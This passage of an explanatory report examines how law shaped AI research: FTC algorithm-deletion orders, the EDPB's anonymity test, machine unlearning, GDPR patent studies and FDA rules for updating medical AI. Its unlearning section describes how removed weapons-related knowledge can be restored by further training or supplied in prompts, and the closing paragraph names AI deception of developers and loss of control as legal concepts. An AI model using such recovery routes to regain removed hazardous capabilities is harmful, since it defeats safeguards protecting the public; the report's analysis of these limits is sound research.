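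By January 2024, the FTC had used this remedy in three more settlements: one with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, one with the education company Edmodo, and one with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The WW case concerned an app that collected children's data. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* reports that WW and Kurbo had to delete all algorithms built even partly on data they had improperly collected from children.

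These orders punish unlawful data collection and do not arise from individual erasure requests. They don't require unlearning either. A company that must delete every model built "in part" on the data gains nothing by showing that it has removed the data's influence, unless the FTC agrees to accept that instead. But the threat of losing a whole model gives companies a reason to invest in methods that might persuade a regulator to accept less than full deletion.

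In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data itself counts as personal data. The EDPB answered that December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that such models are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data from it directly and that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must judge this case by case.

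If a company trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, provided that this involves no personal data. Otherwise, regulators may order the company to erase the unlawfully processed data or, where proportionate, the whole data set or the model itself, according to a summary on Mondaq. The law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* also lists retraining as a measure regulators may order.

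The EDPB's test for anonymity depends on what someone could extract from a model, whereas researchers had been working on exact unlearning, which requires removing a record's influence entirely. The hospital could remove one patient's influence from its model and still fail the test because data about the other 9,999 might be extractable. A model trained with differential privacy might pass, even though every patient still influences it slightly. Researchers had chosen their strict definition of unlearning to match a legal duty that nobody had yet specified, and it seems to have been the wrong choice for meeting this test. It still suits a person who withdraws consent and wants her data's influence removed from the model.

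The right to erasure gave machine unlearning its standard of success and motivated much of the field's early work on neural networks, though it probably did not start the field. So far, regulators' known orders give little sign that this work has helped people get their data erased.

### Looking for other laws to satisfy

Marino and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether the right to be forgotten really justifies unlearning research, and propose the EU's AI Act as a new and possibly better reason for it. In this case the method came first, and researchers went looking for legal duties that it might fulfil. They found six possible uses, each with serious gaps:

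| Possible use under the AI Act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Making a model more accurate | Finding the mislabelled or outdated records that cause its errors |
| Reducing bias | Unlearning cannot supply missing data about a neglected group |
| Stopping attackers from extracting confidential data | It may expose other records, and differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee |
| Undoing the effects of planted data | The planted records are hard to find, and current methods mostly fail |
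| Preventing dangerous outputs | It is unclear which data the model should forget |
| Respecting copyright | It cannot undo a breach that happened during training, and similar outputs may still appear |

Marino and colleagues ask researchers to close the technical gaps and legislators to endorse unlearning explicitly as a way to comply. A safer law would name the result legislators want instead of a method, because other methods already work at least as well for several of these uses, and endorsing unlearning could draw effort away from them.

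### Removing dangerous knowledge

Article 17 protects personal data, but some researchers now use unlearning to try to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in 2024 for governments meeting in Seoul, said unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for carrying out cyberattacks or making explosives, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

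Researchers often test unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security risks. They ask a language model the questions before and after unlearning, and treat a lower score afterwards as evidence that the dangerous knowledge is gone.

The mathematical definition of deletion does not work for removing dangerous knowledge. It compares the model with one trained without a particular person's record, but no one can list all the records that teach a model how to make a toxic molecule. Developers can leave out a few plainly dangerous items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. A model could still work out formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course, and removing all of chemistry would make it useless to chemistry students and drug researchers. Most methods therefore adjust the model to make dangerous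 answers less likely. Cooper and colleagues think this resembles alignment techniques more than unlearning.

The effect of unlearning does not seem to last. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed a model's ability to answer questions about biological hazards, then recovered it by training the model further on unrelated, harmless material. A user can also supply the missing information in a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as before. Multiple-choice tests do not check for this. Marino and colleagues report that unlearning methods also tend to fail against new kinds of attack.

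A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters and control who trains it further, but once it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can download them and train the model further. A low score straight after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that a published model is safe.

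## Is there statistical evidence that privacy law changed what AI developers invent?

Counts of papers on explanation or unlearning cannot show how much of that work would have appeared without the GDPR. Economists have tried to estimate the regulation's effect on patents by comparing inventors it affects a lot with inventors it affects less. The most relevant study found a shift of one or two percentage points towards AI methods that need less data. Two other studies counted different patents from different dates, and their results appear to contradict each other.

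### What happens when data become more expensive

These comparisons rest on the theory of *directed technological change*. In this theory, inventors work on what they expect to be profitable, so a policy that changes prices can change the direction of invention as well as the amount. For example, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) cites studies in which carbon pricing shifted patenting from combustion to clean technologies.

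The GDPR makes personal data more expensive to use because a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, and has to answer requests for access and erasure. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that firms responded as if data had become 20% more expensive. They also found that data and computing power are strong complements, so a firm cannot easily make up for missing data by buying more computers. In the theory, this favours inventions that get more out of each record, because a firm that cannot easily replace an expensive input gains most by using it more efficiently.

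The incentive was probably weak for most firms, since their total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.5%. AI developers use far more data than the average firm, so their incentive may have been stronger.

*Data-intensive innovation and the State*, by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, examines the opposite situation, in which companies gained data. Among Chinese facial recognition firms with public security contracts, those whose contracts gave them access to more government data went on to produce more software, for commercial customers as well as for the government.

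### Data-saving and data-intensive patents

In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) tested whether the GDPR changed what AI developers invent. They sorted AI technologies by how much data each needs and examined patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021.

A *data-intensive* method needs many examples to work well, while a *data-saving* method needs fewer. For example, a company that wants to detect a rare disease in X-rays could train a neural network from scratch on 100,000 labelled scans, which is data-intensive. Two data-saving alternatives are to adapt a network already trained on other images using a few hundred scans, and to generate artificial scans to add to a small real collection.

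Frey and his two colleagues then compared applicants by their exposure to EU markets, before and after the GDPR. The idea is that a firm with many European customers has more reason to respond to the regulation than a firm with few. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally* describes how an earlier study of the GDPR measured exposure, as the share of output that each industry in each country sold to the EU. In its simplest form, a comparison like this estimates

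*s*ₐₜ = *α*ₐ + *γ*ₜ + *β* × *E*ₐ × *P*ₜ,

plus an error term. Here *s*ₐₜ is the data-saving share of applicant *a*'s AI patents in year *t*, and *E*ₐ is the applicant's exposure. *P*ₜ is 1 from 2018 onwards and 0 before. The term *α*ₐ allows for lasting differences between applicants, and *γ*ₜ allows for changes that affect everyone in a given year. The effect of the law is *β*.

For example, suppose two firms start with a data-saving share of 20%. The first sells 60% of its output to the EU, and its share rises to 23%. The second sells 10% there, and its share rises to 21%. The first firm's share rose by two percentage points more, and its exposure is 50 points higher. *β* is therefore 2 ÷ 0.5, or four points for a firm that sells everything to the EU.

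AI patenting as a whole moved towards data-intensive methods over the 2010s. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to the EU moved towards data-saving methods instead, and firms based in the EU accounted for most of the difference. According to a study quoted in the blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, exposed applicants increased data-saving patents and reduced data-intensive ones by about 1% in absolute terms. Among EU-based applicants, data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points after 2018 and data-intensive patents fell by 1.5.

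Since the gain and the loss almost cancel out, these are probably changes in the make-up of each applicant's AI patents. Their importance depends on the starting shares. An increase of 1.6 percentage points is a 16% rise if the data-saving share began at 10%, but a 4% rise if it began at 40%.

Frey and colleagues also found that the GDPR appears to have reduced the total number of AI patents in the EU. This complicates the result, because the data-saving share of patents can rise without any new data-saving inventions. For example, if an applicant would otherwise have filed 20 data-saving patents and 80 data-intensive ones, and the regulation stopped seven or eight of the data-intensive projects, the data-saving share would rise from 20% to about 21.6%. Frey and colleagues report that data-saving patents increased, but if they measured that increase as a share, some of it could reflect abandoned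 projects.

Another possible explanation is that European firms would have specialised in data-saving methods even without the law. Data-intensive AI became much more profitable in the 2010s for companies that already held data on hundreds of millions of customers, and most of these were American or Chinese. EU-based firms drove the result, which slightly favours this explanation because the GDPR also applies to American firms with European customers. But a firm based in the EU may have to follow the regulation in nearly everything it does, while an American firm can follow it only for its European customers and develop its models with data from elsewhere.

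Their last finding is that the GDPR reinforced the dominance of established firms. This is plausible, since a large company can spread the cost of a legal department over many products and already has its own data. But the underlying trend is disputed. Frey and colleagues found that AI patenting became more concentrated among established firms over the period. Another patent study, by Vivarelli and colleagues, found that it became less concentrated because of new, young and smaller applicants. Researchers who use different methods to identify AI patents often get very different sets, which may explain part of the disagreement.

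### Fewer AI patents after 2011?

In *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) asked whether the GDPR reduced AI invention overall. They counted 559,962 AI patents from the US patent office by country and year, for 48 countries from 2000 to 2019, and compared EU members with countries that had less strict privacy laws. They left out six countries, including Japan, Israel and Switzerland, whose laws were about as strict as the GDPR.

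EU countries produced fewer AI patents than expected from the comparison. Yoon and his co-authors got consistent results when they counted AI publications or AI companies instead of patents.

The main weakness is that Yoon and colleagues date the GDPR's effect from 2011, on the grounds that the EU's data protection supervisor set out a comprehensive approach to reform that year and businesses began to prepare. It is reasonable to look for effects before a law is passed, but in 2011 the Commission had not yet published its proposal and nobody knew what the final text would require. That date is also one year before neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. The companies that gained most from that breakthrough were largely in the United States and China. If American and Chinese patenting took off after 2012 for this reason, Europe would seem to fall behind from about 2011 even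 without the GDPR.

Using a shorter period before 2011 gave the same result, but this does not address the problem of events after 2011. A test of whether the gap widened starting in 2016 or 2018 would be more convincing.

Yoon and colleagues also report that the effect was weaker in countries with more individualist cultures and stronger in those with cultures less tolerant of uncertainty. The EU had at most 28 members in those years, so these differences are based on few cases.

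### Security patents and the problem of quality

Tomić and Dragičević reach a much more favourable view of EU regulation in their discussion paper for the London School of Economics. They used European Patent Office applications to compare growth in the EU and the United States after the GDPR, the European Green Deal on climate policy, and the AI Act.

To test the GDPR's effect, they counted about 120,000 patents on computer security and cryptography, the classes that contain most privacy technology, rather than AI patents. They compared the average for 2015–17 with the average for 2019–22, first for all of these patents and then for a subset they call high quality.

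| Growth in security and cryptography patents | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All patents | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| "High-quality" patents | 70.9% | 44.2% |

The EU fell behind by about 25 percentage points on the full count but led by about 27 on the restricted count. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the regulation discouraged minor filings while valuable invention continued or increased.

This reading depends on the paper's measure of quality, which counts a patent if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors from at least three. That measures international collaboration. A team from Paris, Munich and Eindhoven qualifies, but a team from Boston, Austin and Seattle does not, however good its invention. European collaborations may have grown for reasons other than privacy law, such as EU research grants that require partners in several countries. Counting how often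 later patents cite each invention would be a better measure of quality.

*Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents worldwide, found that China has the most patents but American patents receive the most citations, and that Europe is marginal.

Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted average of other countries (70% the United States and 30% Japan) chosen to match the EU's record before 2018. After 2018, the share of security patents was 4.6 percentage points lower in the real EU than in the synthetic one. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the calculation for each of 11 other countries as if it had adopted the GDPR. The EU ranked third of 12, which gives a *p*-value of 0.25, so the gap is weak evidence that the regulation had any effect.

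They emphasise that EU patenting did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three sets of rules. This rules out a collapse, but the rules could still have reduced invention if it would have grown faster without them. Their test of the AI Act is also limited because it compares AI patents in 2016–20 with those in 2021, when the Commission had only just proposed the Act and nobody yet had to comply.

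In another test, they used the running total of official EU documents on privacy to predict the number of security patents each year. Once they included this total, the start of the GDPR in 2018 added almost nothing to the prediction. They infer that inventors respond to policy signals that accumulate over years rather than to the day a law applies. That could be true, and it would support Yoon and colleagues' choice of an early date. But a running total never falls, so it would also predict anything else that grew steadily over the same years.

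### Why the results differ

The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly measure different things.

| Study | Patents counted | Comparison | Effect starts | Result for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | AI, sorted by need for data | Applicants less exposed to the EU | 2018 | Shift to data-saving methods, lower total |
| Yoon and colleagues | All AI, at the US office | Countries with less strict privacy laws | 2011 | Lower total |
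| Tomić and Dragičević | Security and cryptography, at the European office | United States and the rest of the world | 2018 | Slower growth overall, faster in the "high-quality" subset |

A privacy law could reduce the number of AI patents, shift the rest towards methods that need less data, and increase research on encryption at the same time. Only Frey and colleagues' study measures the direction of AI invention.

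The choice of patent office also matters, because inventors tend to file at home first and go abroad only with inventions that seem worth the cost. The European Patent Office, or EPO, reports that filings in a group of AI fields, including machine learning and image recognition, have grown by an average of 28% a year since 2019, and that applicants from its member states stayed ahead of Asian and American ones. Yoon and colleagues would miss any of these inventions that nobody patented in the United States. (The office's members include non-EU countries such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so its figures do not describe the EU alone.)

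I have found no full replication of the data-saving result, and student theses are the nearest thing to one.

In a bachelor's thesis, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, Rydfors (2025) compared AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those in Canada and Israel, and found no statistically significant effect of the GDPR on the total number of patents and no significant shift towards data-saving fields. A comparison of five countries could easily miss a change of one or two percentage points, and Israel is a poor control because its privacy law was already strict. In a master's thesis, *The effect of the GDPR on AI innovation*, Desmet (2025) found mostly negative but non-significant effects on AI patents, publications and venture capital. Neither thesis deserves much weight, but they show that the effect is not large enough to appear in every reasonable comparison.

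### What patents miss

Much of the research in the earlier cases would not appear in a patent count. Researchers published most explanation and unlearning methods as papers and released many as free software. Companies can also keep methods secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did with its credit scores. If the GDPR made European firms more inclined to patent data-saving methods they would otherwise have kept secret, the patent data would show a shift in invention even though the firms had only changed what they patented.

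Yoon and colleagues' count of publications provides a little evidence about the total, but it does not show whether the papers were about data-saving methods. A stronger test would sort papers and software by how much data they need, as Frey and colleagues did with patents, and check whether papers, software and patents all changed in the same direction.

A data-saving patent is also an imperfect sign that the law is achieving its aim. The GDPR requires organisations to use no more personal data than their purpose needs, so methods that work with fewer records could help them comply. But the regulation covers only personal data, so a method that halves the number of engine-sensor readings a factory needs would count as data-saving without improving anyone's privacy.

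### Before large language models

Frey and colleagues studied patents only up to 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Large language models train on a substantial part of the public internet, so the AI systems that use the most data spread only after the period studied. Patenting has also grown since then, with 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier, according to IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026).

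These models also make the two kinds of method harder to tell apart. A European company can adapt an existing language model with a few hundred examples. Its invention would count as data-saving, but it depends on a model that another company, perhaps an American one, trained on trillions of words. If many European firms work this way, their patents could look increasingly data-saving even as the AI they rely on uses more personal data.

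The GDPR probably moved some patenting by EU-based firms towards data-saving AI in its first few years, but the shift was small. The evidence for it comes mainly from one study, and part of the shift may reflect projects that firms dropped. The evidence that the GDPR reduced the total number of European AI patents is weaker, because that effect is harder to separate from the rapid growth of American and Chinese AI. None of these studies can show how the GDPR has affected the development of large language models.

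A proposed change to the GDPR could provide a better test. Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on "legitimate interest", rather than consent, to train AI models on personal data. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a European think-tank report, supports the change because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back AI development. If the difficulty of using personal data pushed European firms towards methods that need less data, the change should weaken that push, and the firms most exposed to EU markets should change the most.

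## How have medical device rules shaped research on AI in medicine?

In the United States, a company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software for diagnosing or treating patients. The FDA's published list of authorised AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Of these, 76% were in radiology, the specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans.

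The list shows what companies sell, which can differ from what researchers study. A company can build a product on a method that academics published years earlier, and academics study many models that nobody plans to sell. The rules clearly affect products, but their effect on research is harder to find, except in work on how to update a medical model safely.

### Clearance by comparison with an older device

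Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations from 1995 to 2025. There are three routes to market:

| Route | What the company has to show | AI authorisations |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already sold | 1,376 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device is safe and effective | 37 (2.6%) |
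| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective | 17 (1.2%) |

In a 510(k) comparison, the new device must have the same intended use as an older device, called the *predicate*. The new device's technology may differ if the difference raises no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness and the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

The predicate does not have to use AI. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) traced the 141 main predicates that companies cited for AI devices cleared in 2024 and found that 50 were not AI devices. Predicates also form chains, because a device cleared in 2024 may cite one from 2022 that cited an older one. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez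 and colleagues (2026) argue that gaps in the evidence for an early device can carry over to later devices in the chain.

Companies have a good reason to prefer 510(k). In 2024 the median review took 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo, so a company could save about seven months if its device resembled one already on the market.

### Why most cleared devices are in radiology

The 510(k) route may favour narrow image-reading tools, because it requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed, called a predicate. A program that flags possible strokes on brain scans has a clear intended use and several possible predicates. A program that reads a patient's whole medical record and suggests what might be wrong probably has no predicate.

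But 510(k) is open to every specialty, and radiology's share of AI authorisations has changed a lot while it remained the main route. Lee and Youn found that the share rose from 36% in 1995–2015 to 86% in 2020–22, then fell to 78% in 2023–25. They point to causes outside the law. Hospitals adopted a common digital format for scans decades before other specialties had comparable data, researchers had large collections of labelled images, and reading an image is a well-defined task. Scanner manufacturers could also add AI to machines they already sold. Radiology made up 93% of AI devices from large established companies and 72% from start-ups, although both faced the same rules.

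*Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorted devices by function and found that interpreting images and signals was the most common function in both countries, at 58% of American listings and 38% of Australian ones. The Australian list had only 125 devices, and some companies sell in both countries, so the difference is weak evidence that American rules matter.

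Data and technology had begun to concentrate AI products in medical imaging, and the 510(k) route probably strengthened that concentration, because each cleared image reader can serve as a predicate for the next. Research on medical images grew because neural networks succeeded at recognising photographs after 2012, and it would very likely have grown under any approval system.

### Tests on old scans

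A *retrospective* study tests a model on data that hospitals have already collected, while a *prospective* study sets up the test before collecting the data. The difference matters because stored scans often don't reflect the blurred images, unusual patients and hurried staff involved in actual use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that a company can get 510(k) clearance without prospective testing on people.

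In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020, and found that companies had tested 126 of them only retrospectively. They also trained models on X-rays from one hospital to detect collapsed lungs, and the models did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

Later counts look slightly better but do not show that testing had improved. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. More than half of the public summaries did not state how the company had collected its data. Of the 305 that did, 252 described retrospective collection and 49 prospective. Six of the 691 devices had a randomised trial.

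Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence that devices help patients. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by early December 2025 to registered trials. Most of these trials measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Only three measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or patients' ability to function. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

These numbers are probably too low, because the researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and could have missed trials that hospitals registered after clearance. Survival is also the wrong test for some products. Doctors already know how to use the volume of a heart chamber, for example, so software that measures it can be judged by whether it matches an expert. The lack of trials is more worrying for software that changes who gets treated, or how soon.

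Machine-learning researchers habitually test models on stored data because it is cheap and lets them compare methods. Retrospective accuracy studies therefore did not originate with the 510(k) route, but the route lets a company stop there. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, so a rule requiring trials would put the cost on the organisations that already pay for most of them.

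IDx-DR, an early product now called LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. It had no predicate, so it went through the more demanding De Novo review, which it passed in 2018. Its maker had first tested it prospectively on 900 patients in ten primary care clinics. This case alone cannot show that the review led to stronger evidence, because a company that wants to replace a specialist's judgment has to offer better evidence anyway.

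### Locked models and changing hospitals

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. It defines a *locked* algorithm as one that always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. The AI software the FDA had authorised until then was typically locked.

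A locked model suits a single review before sale. If a company shows that its software finds 88% of collapsed lungs, that figure applies only to the version it tested. A model that kept learning in hospitals might find 93% a year later, or 80%, and the FDA would have no evidence of either change. Developers also had technical reasons to lock their models. A model can pick up errors from bad new data, and hospitals often take weeks to confirm the diagnoses it would learn from.

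But even an unchanged model may become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners, treats different patients or revises its procedures. Researchers call this *dataset shift* or *drift*. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) describes an example. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model, made by the software company Epic, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, and the model was raising false alarms.

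The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but under the existing rules the FDA expected many retrained models to need a new review. At the median review time of about five months, a company that retrained every three months would have its next version ready before the FDA had finished reviewing the last. The rules therefore protected patients from untested changes but slowed repairs to models that had started to fail.

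### Permission for future changes

In the 2019 paper, the FDA proposed letting a company submit its planned changes along with the original device. The agency would review the plan once, and the company could then make those changes without applying again. The FDA warned that it might need new legal powers to do this fully, and Congress granted them in December 2022. The agency published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025.

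A *predetermined change control plan* has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. The software flags 88% of X-rays that show a collapsed lung (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

The company describes two modifications. It will retrain the model every year to raise its sensitivity, and it will extend the software to X-ray machines from a second manufacturer.

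To test each retrained version under the protocol, the company will collect 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 2,000 without, from five hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists will decide the correct answers. To pass, a version must have a 95% confidence interval whose lower end is above 88% for both sensitivity and specificity. It must also find at least 88% of collapsed lungs in a separate set of 300 from the second manufacturer's machines.

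In the impact assessment's example, a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, 200 of which show a collapsed lung. With each extra percentage point of sensitivity, the software would find two more of these patients. If specificity fell by the full two points that the protocol allows, the software would raise 196 more false alarms. To limit the harm, the company will tell hospitals that a radiologist must still read every X-ray, and it will restore the previous version if false alarms rise too far.

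A year later, the retrained model flags 910 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs and correctly leaves 1,790 of the other 2,000 X-rays unflagged.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.0% | 89.2% to 92.8% | Passes |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 88.2% to 90.8% | Passes |
| Sensitivity on the second manufacturer's machines | 255 of 300, or 85% | Not part of the test | Fails |

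The company can release the new version for the original machines without a new submission, but not yet for the others. If it released the version for those machines despite the failed test, it would generally be selling the device illegally.

The FDA generally expects planned changes to keep a device within its original purpose. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a company has software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The company retrains the model on the same images to find collapsed lungs as well, with equal accuracy, but it still needs to file a new submission because its plan did not mention this use.

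### Research on safe updating

Small losses in performance can add up over repeated updates. Suppose the X-ray company could release any version that was at most two percentage points less sensitive than the one before. Five updates that each lost two points would all pass, and sensitivity would fall from 88% to 78%. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this gradual decline in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They called it "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where a series of slightly worse drugs can each pass a comparison with the last. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies. They designed other policies that limited the number of bad approvals and still let useful updates through.

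Comparing every version with the original device prevents this kind of decline, and the FDA does so in its example plan for a patient monitor. But a harmful update can still pass by luck. If a company tests ten harmful updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

The law clearly influenced this research. Feng and colleagues took their question from the FDA's practice of approving locked algorithms and reviewing each update separately, and they adapted their term for an approval policy, "algorithmic change protocol", from the 2019 paper. Without a system of approvals, they would have had no approval policy to design. Their methods also serve the law's purpose, because a company that used them would be less likely to replace a model with a worse one. The FDA reports that numerous journal articles discussed its proposal, and one of its examples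 is a paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues on building models that remain stable when data change.

The law probably had less influence on research into detecting drift. The most direct method is to compare a model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses, but those may arrive late or never, so researchers also monitor the data going into a model and the predictions coming out. For example, the original X-ray software would flag about 12% of X-rays at the imaginary hospital. If it flagged 18% one month, images from a new machine might be causing errors, or the hospital might have treated more injured people. Either could explain the higher rate, so someone has to check a sample of X-rays. Banks face the same difficulty with models that detect fraud, so researchers would study drift even without a device law. In 2025, the FDA gave medical developers another reason to study it by issuing draft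 guidance that discusses monitoring for drift after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

Few companies had adopted change control plans by the end of 2024. Almarie and colleagues found them in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised that year. These were 15 radiology devices (12% of all radiology devices authorised) and 13 other devices (30% of the rest). Companies could use the plans before the final guidance appeared in December, but many may have been waiting for it.

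A plan also does not show that a company has updated anything. One documented update is to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and its makers had to check that it did not do meaningfully worse than the old one in any subgroup they examined. The update replaced one locked model with another. The possibility of models that update themselves automatically had prompted the FDA's 2019 paper. The agency will consider plans for such models, but it encourages companies to discuss them with it first.

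Generative AI makes the old categories harder to apply. A language model whose output is partly random can answer the same question differently each time, so it does not meet the 2019 definition of a locked algorithm even if nobody changes it. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

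### The European system

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies assess most medical devices, and no central agency clears them. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. Manufacturers must evaluate the clinical evidence for a device, and have less freedom than in the United States to rely on a competitor's product.

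Europe has had no public list of AI devices as detailed as the FDA's, so it is difficult to tell whether these rules have produced better evidence. European and US rules on updates have become more similar. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn does not require a new assessment if the provider specified the change in advance.

### Advice that doctors can check

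Some medical software needs no permission from the FDA. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, excluded certain software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional who can "independently review the basis" for them and does not rely primarily on the software (quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy).

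The exemption appears to give companies a strong reason to invest in explainable AI for some products, since software whose advice doctors can check might avoid FDA review altogether. It gives no such reason for software that analyses medical images, which accounts for most cleared AI devices, because the exemption does not cover it. A company that adds a heat map to its X-ray software, showing which areas influenced the result, still needs clearance.

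The FDA also recommends providing simpler information than most explanation methods produce. According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, the software or its labelling should include the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. A doctor can use this information to judge how much to trust the software in general, but it does not explain why the software recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

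The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency's commissioner said the change would promote AI innovation, although the guidance never specifically mentions AI. Under the revision, the FDA will not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

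The guidance also treats time pressure as a reason to doubt that a doctor can independently review the software's advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not said which decisions count as time-critical. Sepsis warnings are an obvious candidate. Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without FDA clearance, and Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study in which it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

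The exemption assumes that a doctor who sees the reasons for a recommendation can tell when it is wrong. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) disputed this for current AI. A heat map might highlight the lower left lung on an X-ray, and a doctor who suspects pneumonia will probably assume that the model detected signs of pneumonia there. But the map shows only which area influenced the prediction, and the influence might have come from a tube or a shadow. The explanation then reassures the doctor without giving any evidence that the prediction is right. The three researchers thought that explanations could help developers examine a model, but that doctors should rely on thorough testing.

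A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues supports them. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems from written cases that included X-rays. Some saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80. These predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps that could have revealed the bias accompanied the predictions, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines could have been due to chance.

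Ghassemi and colleagues' argument has two good replies. Cynthia Rudin had argued in 2019 that developers should build models simple enough for people to read when decisions are important, which avoids a separate explanation that may not match the model. Explanations can also work when people have time to learn from them, as the StarCraft II players in the military programme did, though a busy ward is a very different setting. For heat maps in routine care, Ghassemi and colleagues are more convincing.

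The exemption is unlikely to have caused much of the growth in papers on explainable AI, although that growth began in the year it became law. Much of the research on explaining medical AI concerns images, which the exemption excludes, and the FDA did not finalise its first guidance on the exemption until 2022. The exemption may have had more effect on how companies design and document software that works from patient records. Finding an effect on research would require checking whether papers on explaining record-based models increased faster than papers on explaining image-based models, especially in the United States.

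## Which safety concepts have legislators written into law for the most capable AI models?

Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws about the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Some terms in these laws and their supporting official documents, including loss of control and deception of a developer, come from alignment research. Others come from company safety policies or older laws on machines and banks. Few of these terms had an agreed measurement when legislators adopted them.

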